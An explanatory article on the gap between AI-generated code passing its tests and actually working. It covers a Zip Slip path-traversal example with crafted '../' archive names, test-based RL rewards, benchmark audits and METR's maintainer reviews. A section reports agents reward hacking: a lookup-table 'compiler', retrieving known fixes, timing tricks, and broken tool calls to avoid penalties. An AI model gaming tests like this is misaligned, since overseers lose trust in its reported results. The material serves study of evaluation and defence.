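# Does AI-generated code that compiles and passes its tests count as working code? Security, maintainability and technical debt

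## What compiling, passing tests and working each mean

AI-generated code is source code that a language model writes in response to a request in ordinary language. Early tools suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. A coding agent is a language model that can read a repository (the stored files and history of a software project), edit files, run commands and repeat these steps until it marks the task as done. Its work usually reaches a project as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for that code base, reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

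The simplest way to judge such code is to run it. A test suite automatically runs the code on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. Code is functionally correct if it meets the specification on those inputs. Researchers score models in much the same way. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, grades answers with tests hidden from the model, as Saad, Ernst and colleagues explain in *SENAI* (2025). The usual score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes.

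Critics object that code can pass every test and still be insecure, slow, fragile or hard to change. They add that the hours saved in writing it are later spent on upkeep, which means fixing, updating and understanding the code. One short program is enough to prove the first claim, but no single example can show whether upkeep generally uses up the hours saved.

### A document importer and its test

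Suppose a company wants its users to upload ZIP archives of documents, and needs an importer that unpacks each archive into a folder. A model might write this in Python:

```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive) as z:
        for name in z.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):      # an entry for a folder
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
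            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(z.read(name))
```

The loop takes each name stored in the archive, joins it to the destination folder and writes the contents there. A reasonable test packs one letter and checks that it arrives:

```python
def test_import(tmp_path):
    archive = tmp_path / "in.zip"
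    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive, "w") as z:
        z.writestr("letters/may.txt", "hello")
    import_archive(archive, tmp_path / "docs")
    assert (tmp_path / "docs/letters/may.txt").read_text() == "hello"
```

When code passes its test, "it works" could mean any of eight things, roughly from least to most demanding: the code compiles, runs, passes the visible tests, passes hidden tests, is secure, is efficient, withstands failures, or is easy to change.

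Code can easily meet one of the lower standards and fail the next. If `os.path.join` is misspelled as `os.path.jion`, Python still compiles the file, but the program crashes on the first upload. An importer that writes every file empty runs to the end without an error. The visible test would catch that mistake, but only for the archive it contains. An importer missing the two lines that skip folder entries still passes the test, because the test's archive has no such entry. Many ZIP tools do add one, and the importer would then stop with an error. A hidden test using an archive with a folder entry would catch the mistake.

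The gap between passing tests and working can be wide when an agent writes both a program and its tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents built a version of make, a tool that assembles software from its source files. It passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program.

Hidden tests are a better check, but they cover only what the grader thought to check. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were asked for a software library. When the grading tests were part of their development loop, the agents passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library itself as dead code or did not build it. Tests can also fail good code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 benchmark tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve. The audit found material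 problems in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them. The ladder is therefore only approximate, because a program can fail a faulty test and still work.

### The archive that the tests leave out

Now change one line of the test, so that the archive holds a different name:

```python
z.writestr("../settings.ini", "changed")
```

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". If the importer unpacks into `/srv/docs`, the joined path is `/srv/docs/../settings.ini`, which the operating system resolves to `/srv/settings.ini`. The importer then overwrites a file outside its folder that the uploader should not be able to change. An absolute name such as `/srv/settings.ini` has the same effect, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part starts from the root.

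This weakness is *CWE-22* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of security weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. CWE-22 covers file paths that lead outside a restricted directory. The consequences can be much worse than a spoiled settings file, because an attacker who can overwrite a program or a library may be able to run their own code.

An ordinary test suite misses this flaw mostly because functional tests sample the inputs people are likely to send, and nobody produces such an archive by accident. The security company Snyk gave the flaw its popular name in 2018. Its *Zip Slip Vulnerability* notes that archive tools don't typically let users add files with these paths, so an attacker has to craft them by hand. Every archive from an honest user will unpack correctly, and so will every test archive that a developer makes from sample documents.

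Reading the code is not a reliable check either, because the danger depends on details outside it. According to the Python documentation's *zipfile* page, `extractall` strips the ".." parts from names. The importer is exposed only because it reads the contents and builds the path itself. For tar archives, according to the documentation's *tarfile* page, `extractall` trusted the archive fully by default up to version 3.13, and from 3.14 it refuses paths outside the destination. The same line of source, with the same passing test, can therefore be open to attack on a server running Python 3.13 and much safer on one running 3.14. Static analysis, which inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it, can sometimes find what the tests leave out. For example, CodeQL has a rule for the tar version of this flaw, *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction*.

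Fixing the path would still leave the importer short of the next two standards. It loads each document whole into memory, which is fine for a five-byte letter but could crash the importer on a huge file. Python's *bpo-36260*, an addition to the manual, lists further pitfalls of the ZIP library. A "ZIP bomb", a small archive that expands enormously, can fill the disk. An interruption can leave the archive half unpacked, and a second extraction overwrites existing files without confirmation. Tests for such problems are rare even when the purpose of a change is to fix one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for performance problems and found that only one in nine included a performance test.

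### Four copies of the same line

The path flaw takes a few lines to close, along the lines that the Python documentation suggests:

```python
def safe_path(folder, name):
    root = os.path.abspath(folder)
    target = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
        raise ValueError("entry leaves the folder")
    return target
```

If the whole product builds its paths in one shared function, the repair is one edit and one new test. But if the preview generator, the attachment downloader and the backup tool each contain their own version of the path-joining line, because whoever wrote them (person or model) found it quicker to write the line again than to look for an existing one, somebody has to find all four places. The copies may also differ. One might delete "../" from names, but according to MITRE's entry, removing both matches from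 `.../...//` leaves a new "../". Another might check only that the path begins with the right folder, and `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes that check. Somebody has to read, replace and test each copy, and if they miss one, the product remains vulnerable while the team believes it is fixed.

On the day of the first release, the tidy product and the one with four copies pass exactly the same tests.

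Technical debt is the extra future work caused by a change that meets today's need but makes later changes harder. The metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham, who was building software for managing cash investments. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), he compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if a prompt rewrite pays it back. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. He assumed that such code "may work fine" and satisfy the customer, so the metaphor has always covered code that works now but is hard to change later.

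In an example from *Technical Debt* (2019), by the software writer Martin Fowler, a new feature takes six days to add to messy code but would take four if the code were clean. The two extra days are the interest on the debt, and the five days needed to clean up the code are the principal. For a single feature, cleaning up first takes longer, nine days against six. For n similar features, it takes 5 + 4n days against 6n, so it saves time from the third feature on (17 days against 18).

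The metaphor is loose in several places, and some of them matter for AI-generated code:

- A bank charges interest as time passes. Fowler points out that bad code charges it only when somebody has to work on that code, so an ugly module that nobody touches costs nothing.
- Nobody can measure the principal or the interest objectively. Fowler's four, five and six days are estimates, and he rates the accuracy of such estimates as low.
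- People take out loans on purpose. Much technical debt is inadvertent, in that a team sees what the design should have been only after building it, and Fowler's companion piece *Technical Debt Quadrant* concedes that this has no financial parallel he can think of.
- A security hole hardly fits at all. The importer's flaw charges nothing for years and then perhaps everything at once, whether or not anyone edits the file.

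Cunningham meant something narrower by "technical debt" than most people who now use the term. In a 2009 talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he said he was never in favour of writing code poorly. He used "debt" to mean the gap between a program and what its programmers had since learned about the problem, and repaying it depended on code clean enough to rework. Generated code fits this definition poorly, since it may not record anyone's understanding in the first place. But the term has broadened considerably since 1992, and people arguing about AI use the broader sense.

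### Where the argument comes from, and its four premises

*The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* is a 2025 vision paper by Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues from GENIUS, a European project with more than 30 industrial and academic partners. They write that most development of language models has focused on "functionally and syntactically correct code". Many benchmarks ignore design, so a model can score well with badly structured programs. They argue that this leads to systems that are hard to maintain, technical debt and higher long-term costs. The paper collects concerns and cites other people's findings, but it does not measure this full sequence of effects.

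Much of the reasoning appeared eight months earlier in *SENAI*, which the GENIUS paper cites. There, Saad and colleagues call correctness necessary but not sufficient. They connect this to technical debt by noting that some models, including WizardCoder and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, had struggled with object-oriented design, and that it was therefore "reasonable to assume" such models may produce poorly structured code. Those models are now several generations old.

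Mark Levison, who sells training courses to software teams, makes the strongest version of the argument in Agile Pain Relief's *GenAI Code Quality*, last updated in February 2026. He says the GENIUS researchers believe training comes down to pass or fail, with no reward for code that is easy to maintain, but their paper doesn't claim this. He also cites *SENAI* for the claim that reward functions produce "correct but brittle" code. *SENAI* discusses reinforcement learning mainly as something to add, and mentions one project that already used it to teach readability and style. Levison may still be right about how the companies train their models, but these two papers don't show that he is.

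Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers optimise models for passing tests.
2. Passing leaves other qualities unchecked.
3. The resulting defects persist in the code base and accumulate.
4. Their cost offsets the time saved in writing.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. A company might also reward clean design in training. A team might add the crafted archive to its tests, or run a static analyser on every pull request. Reviewers might catch the four copies before the merge, or the product might be scrapped within a year. If agents make repairs easy enough, even a large debt could take less work to fix than it saved. The last premise could also be true even if the first were false, since programmers were building up ruinous technical debt long before any model was trained.

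The importer shows that the second premise can be true, but how much goes wrong in practice is harder to tell from the data than people on either side tend to suggest. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write Java for 4,442 tasks and checked the output with SonarQube, the static analyser that their employer sells. They report no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the quality of its code, but the comparison depends on how issues are counted. Claude Sonnet 4 passed most often (77%) and had the most issues per passing task (2.11), while OpenCoder-8B passed least often (60%) and had the fewest (1.45). Per thousand lines, however, issues fall with every increase in pass rate across the five models, from 32 for OpenCoder-8B to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4. The per-task figure also doesn't isolate the flaws in code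 that passed, because it divides the issues in all the files, including failing ones, by the number of passes.

That study has no human code for comparison either, and human code can also pass its tests while being flawed. People wrote the software affected by the Zip Slip vulnerability. Snyk counted thousands of affected projects, including some from Amazon, Apache and HP, and traced part of the spread to snippets that developers shared on sites such as StackOverflow. Python's own ZIP library once had the same vulnerability. In February 2013, Iacob (2013) complained in *zipfile.ZipFile overwrites files outside destination path* that the online manual had dropped its warning while users of released versions still lacked the fix.

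The fair comparison for AI-generated code is with what people would have written for the same task, and the findings are mixed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites studies that found frequent vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, alongside one by Asare and colleagues that found it not demonstrably worse than human code. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies and found both improvements and risks, which varied with the prompt, the task specification and the developer's expertise.

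## How passing tests became the target for coding models

The first premise is that developers optimise models for passing tests. They usually train a coding model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes public code. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples, such as good answers to programming requests. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Tests come in at this third stage, since pretraining and fine-tuning work without anybody running the code.

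*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) followed one model through these stages. On 270 held-out bug-fixing tasks, the base model solved 31.9% at the first attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 35.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results raised this to 39.6%, and a reward with extra terms for the agent's own checking raised it to 43.0%.

### From a test result to a reward

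The arithmetic is simple, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets it out. Suppose a task *x* comes with *K* tests, and *s*ₖ(*y*) is 1 if the program *y* passes test *k* and 0 if it fails. The program's pass rate is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{s_1(y) + s_2(y) + \dots + s_K(y)}{K}$$

and the conventional reward is all or nothing:

$$R(x,y) = 1 \text{ if } r(x,y) = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

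Some developers use the pass rate as the reward, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 instead of 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short Python teaching example of the all-or-nothing reward. The code saves the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the test runner reports success. It returns 0.0 if there is any failure or the run takes longer than three seconds.

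Now suppose the document importer needs a function that recognises pictures. One model attempt might be:

```python
def is_image(name):
    return name.lower().endswith((".png", ".jpg", ".gif"))
```

and another:

```python
def is_image(name):
    n = name.lower()
    flag = False
    if n[-4:] == ".png":
        flag = True
    else:
        if n[-4:] == ".jpg":
            flag = True
        elif n[-4:] == ".gif":
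            flag = True
    if flag == True:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

The two functions give the same answer for every possible file name, so any test of their answers gives them the same reward. Adding the ".webp" format to the clean version takes one more item in a list. In the tangled version, the obvious way to add it is to copy a branch and write `n[-4:] == ".webp"`, which is never true because `n[-4:]` has at most four characters and ".webp" has five.

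GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt each task several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward (usually rescaling the result). If the clean and the tangled version pass and two other attempts fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. Both passing versions then get +0.5, so training reinforces them equally. If all four attempts pass, each gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the task, however much the programs differ in quality.

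This reward doesn't favour the tangled version either. The code's style depends on what the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, on chance, and on any other terms the developers put in the reward.

Tests became the usual reward largely because they are easy to produce in bulk. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that takes merged pull requests from GitHub, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the repository to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Their pass/fail result then becomes the reward. *Themis* (2026) calls test execution the dominant source of rewards for code generation. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists methods that use other rewards, including SWE-RL, which rewards similarity to the human fix, and Agentic Rubrics, which scores changes against written criteria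 without running any tests.

### Scoring with pass@k and SWE-bench

Developers mostly score finished models in the same way. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code model, introduced HumanEval, a test-based benchmark that was more rigorous than what was common at the time. According to the summary *Codex*, earlier systems had produced compelling examples in controlled settings but had not shown whether a model could turn a plain-language request into Python that passes tests.

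To estimate pass@k, researchers generate *n* attempts at a problem and count the number *c* that pass. If they then drew *k* of the *n* at random, the chance that all *k* fail is the number of ways to choose *k* failures divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts. Subtracting that from 1 gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If three of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A model that fails seven times out of ten can therefore score 92%, which is useful only to somebody who can tell which of the five attempts is right. The best version of the model in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* scored 43.0% with one attempt and 60.7% with eight. For any value of *k*, tangled code that passes the tests counts as much as clean code that passes them.

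SWE-bench, released in 2023, moved the scoring from short exercises to real repositories. Each task is a resolved issue from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the repository from before the fix, and must write a code change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that grade the change. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, so they catch regressions. For the importer's path flaw, importing an archive that contains `../settings.ini` would be a fail-to-pass test, and importing the archive with one ordinary letter would be a pass-to-pass test. A change has to pass every test in both sets.

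This is a much better imitation of a programmer's job than HumanEval, but still a narrow one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the 500 tasks that human reviewers had selected as sound. Annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of them, and only 4% were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The fixes rated at under 15 minutes changed five lines on average, which leaves little room for good or bad design. The pass-to-pass tests also come only from the test files that the original fix touched, so a change can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

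### Why a finite test suite leaves the program open

Any finite set of tests is compatible with a huge number of different programs. A function that reads a single byte and answers yes or no has 256 possible inputs, so it could behave in 2²⁵⁶ possible ways. Ten tests fix ten answers and leave 2²⁴⁶ possible behaviours. Most real programs accept far more than 256 inputs.

Nearly all of those behaviours are absurd, and a model trained on human code is unlikely to produce them by chance, so the wrong programs that matter are the plausible ones. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), these can pass either because the tests never run the changed code or because they run it without checking the result thoroughly enough.

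One way around the problem is to replace tests with proofs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of a program's required properties that an automatic verifier could prove. On one set of held-out problems, the rate of fully verified programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, which no test suite can do for most programs. But somebody has to write the specification, and even perfect checking of behaviour would not improve maintainability, because the tangled `is_image` would satisfy the same specification as the clean one.

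### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Earlier audits of SWE-bench found that wrong patches (code changes) passed the tests at moderate rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. In another study, 12.75% of 251 patches from an agent running GPT-4 were wrong but still passed.

*SWE-ABS* got a higher figure by writing harder tests. It adds tests for changed code that the original tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, and writes more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all 30 leading submissions changed rank.

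That 20% is only as reliable as the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 where the new tests required something specific to the human fix. They revised or removed those tests, but the problem shows how easily stricter tests can reject correct fixes.

Most of the flaws OpenAI found when it audited 138 SWE-bench tasks were tests that reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the description. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what was described. For instance, the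 description of a mathematics task covered one bug, but its tests covered three.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed. That is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too weak. Even so, the flawed tasks in that sample amount to about 16% of all 500, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier.

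OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an agent-assisted review found 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the smaller part of the problem. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers picked them as the main issue in 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

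A model can pass an over-strict test with a good guess or by reproducing the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found signs of the latter on a task from the web framework Django, where the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Some of the rise in scores therefore reflects what was in the models' training data.

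Faulty tests do more damage in training than in scoring. The Qwen team notes that a model learns the wrong behaviour when an incorrect program passes, and learns to avoid a correct solution when that solution fails. Some tests in the team's own task pool checked something unrelated to the request, and others expected the output to contain the original programmer's spelling mistakes. The team used an AI judge to filter out such tasks. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants, while results on a third variant stayed about the same.

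### Passing without solving the task

A model under pressure to pass can also find ways to pass that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 large tasks to measure it, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Agents could run a visible test suite that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test might use all three in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

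$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs.

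Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly builds every feature but fails to make them work together leaves the same gap as one that memorises answers. The difference may not matter much to whoever has to use the database. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) separates honest work from reward hacking by giving agents a faulty test and telling them not to bypass tests or write special cases for them. An honest agent either solves the problem and fails the test, or stops and reports the fault.

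Agents working in real repositories can also take a shortcut by looking up the fix. The Qwen team trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised this behaviour. With the monitor, passes that used a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of attempts, averaged over three SWE-bench variants, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Any pass that used a shortcut the monitor missed was counted as legitimate, although the team kept adding new tricks to the monitor's list during training.

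The highest recent rate comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding models. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the repository's stored history, instead of working it out. When Cursor removed that history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

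Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1), but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. So in most of those tasks the model could apparently have written a passing fix itself, but looking one up was quicker. That is also sensible for a working programmer to do. It makes the benchmark an unreliable measure of ability, but it is weaker evidence that models produce code that doesn't work than the lookup-table compiler is.

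Models can game speed tests as well as correctness tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task where the model had to make training code faster. The model moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the measured time fell without any real improvement.

### What else goes into the reward

At some companies, passing tests is only part of the target. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on code, a short fine-tuning phase and then reinforcement learning. The reward was based on "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles", with additional rewards for coding style and communication. The team also watched for new habits during training, and at one point saw the model leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. This is some evidence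 that style can drift during reinforcement learning unless somebody attends to it.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to write code that matches human style and preferences for pull requests and to run tests repeatedly until they pass. For the later GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* lists large refactorings and code reviews among the training tasks.

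The effect of a style reward depends on its weight, which small technical choices can change enormously. Suppose two attempts both pass, and the cleaner one gets a bonus of 0.02. After subtracting the average, their scores are +0.01 and −0.01, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a pass and a fail. But GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns both pairs into +1 and −1. A trivial difference in style then counts as much as the difference between passing and failing. Cursor left this step out to avoid that kind of distortion. So if a company says it rewards style, we still know little about how strongly it does so.

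Training signals other than tests may have little to do with maintainability. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding an AI judge with a written rubric, but the rubric covers how the agent diagnoses a fault, checks its fix and uses its tools. The Qwen team also trained on how engineers at its company reacted to a coding assistant. Of the negative reactions, 56.6% concerned errors in execution and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings of the request.

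According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor also turned its customers' reactions into training rewards and released an updated model every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits slightly more often (+2.28%), but some versions of the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls.

Anthropic discloses less about how it trains models to write code. The account of training in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in the company's constitution for Claude, and paid workers who help by choosing between responses, but it doesn't describe how the company rewards code.

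"Optimised only to pass" is thus close to true of the main public benchmarks and roughly true of most published training recipes. It is too strong a description of current commercial models, because Cursor and OpenAI both report other goals, though outsiders mostly can't tell how much those goals count. The timing of the feedback may be harder to overcome as a limit than its content. Tests finish in minutes, and a user who keeps an edit is usually judging it on the day. If somebody loses an afternoon adding ".webp" to the tangled function a year later, that happens far too late for any of these rewards to include it.

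## Changes that pass tests but that maintainers would reject

A maintainer who received the tangled `is_image` in a pull request would probably ask for changes, even though it passes every test that the clean version passes. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens with real agents. It paid maintainers to review agent-written SWE-bench solutions that had already passed the hidden tests. On average, the models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores based on the tests.

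### How METR ran the reviews

Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests and 47 human ones, the original fixes the projects had merged.

The AI changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis uses the 265 changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers also reviewed 31 that had failed, to check the tests.

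METR put each change into a private copy of the GitHub repository, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It didn't tell reviewers whether a person or a model had written the change, though they may sometimes have guessed by recognising a fix from their own project. Reviewers received different models' attempts at the same issue in separate waves, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or milder when they saw an issue again. For each change, a reviewer accepted it or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

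Some conditions favoured the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' changes and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. On the other hand, the projects' automatic checks couldn't run on the old copies of the repositories, so reviewers had only the code itself and the information that it had passed a test-based grader.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

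The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, although their projects had merged all of them. A model that wrote nothing but mergeable code could therefore expect to score about 68% with these reviewers. METR corrects for this by dividing:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted change}}{0.68}$$

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its change on 34%, a gap of 26 points. Maintainers accept 68% of the human fixes, so the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test score stays at 60% because all the human fixes pass the tests, so the gap shrinks to 10 points.

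For the real models, METR reports an average gap of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Those two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. After the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected a little over 40% of the changes that passed. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

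The division is exactly right only if maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept some, the adjusted scores overstate the models' performance. The 68% is also rough, because it comes from just 47 changes. Sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 55% and 81%, which would make the gap roughly 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but a gap remains across that whole range.

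METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This is debatable, since OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench tests reject correct work. Among the 31 failing changes that maintainers looked at, however, the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 issues. METR had not picked those changes at random, but correcting for that error rate barely altered the results.

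The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

Reviewers could reject a change for three reasons, and they used all of them: it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or the code was poor (for example, too long or at odds with the project's conventions). So part of the gap comes from changes that passed the hidden tests but didn't do their job, rather than from style.

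The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests despite functional faults. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over 3.7 Sonnet, though many of its failures were now due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, even though it had about as many passing changes in the sample (61) as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63).

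METR also checked whether maintainers were rejecting changes only over minor details. It counted a change as a success if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human changes reached. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. The trend is based on only five models. When METR kept only those that were state of the art at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed.

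METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so both figures involve some extrapolation. METR trusts the large difference between them but not the trend over time.

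The study's biggest limitation is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise a change after review, and the human fixes in the study had already passed review. METR thinks better prompting and better use of the agents could probably resolve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. In ordinary work, a maintainer who asks for changes gets another version, so many of these rejections would only add a round of review.

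The study is also dated, since the newest model it includes, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year older than current models.

METR ran an earlier, smaller comparison in August 2025, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. The later study is more reliable, but its tasks are much easier. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. An agent has few chances to make a bad design decision in a 17-line fix, so the gap could well be wider for larger changes.

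### FrontierCode's rubrics

Asking maintainers to read every attempt is slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers built the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code base and its guidelines.

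Each task has a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Ordinary tests check behaviour, commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Three of the checks go well beyond the usual grading:

- For test quality, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. A test that passes there would not have caught the problem.
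- For scope, the grader limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that an edit stays inside, for example, a single function.
- Where a task has many valid solutions, a language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's choice of names. This is meant to avoid over-strict tests like those in the `get_annotation` task.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric has two blockers worth 4 points each and two style criteria worth 1 point each. A solution that misses only one style criterion scores 90%, while one that misses only one blocker scores zero, even though it earned 6 of the 10 points.

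The score depends mostly on which criteria the maintainer chose to make blockers. Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 met all the blockers in 57.6% of its attempts on the full set of tasks and scored 53.8%. Its passing solutions therefore earned about 93% of the available points (53.8 / 57.6), so the non-blocking style criteria lowered its score only slightly.

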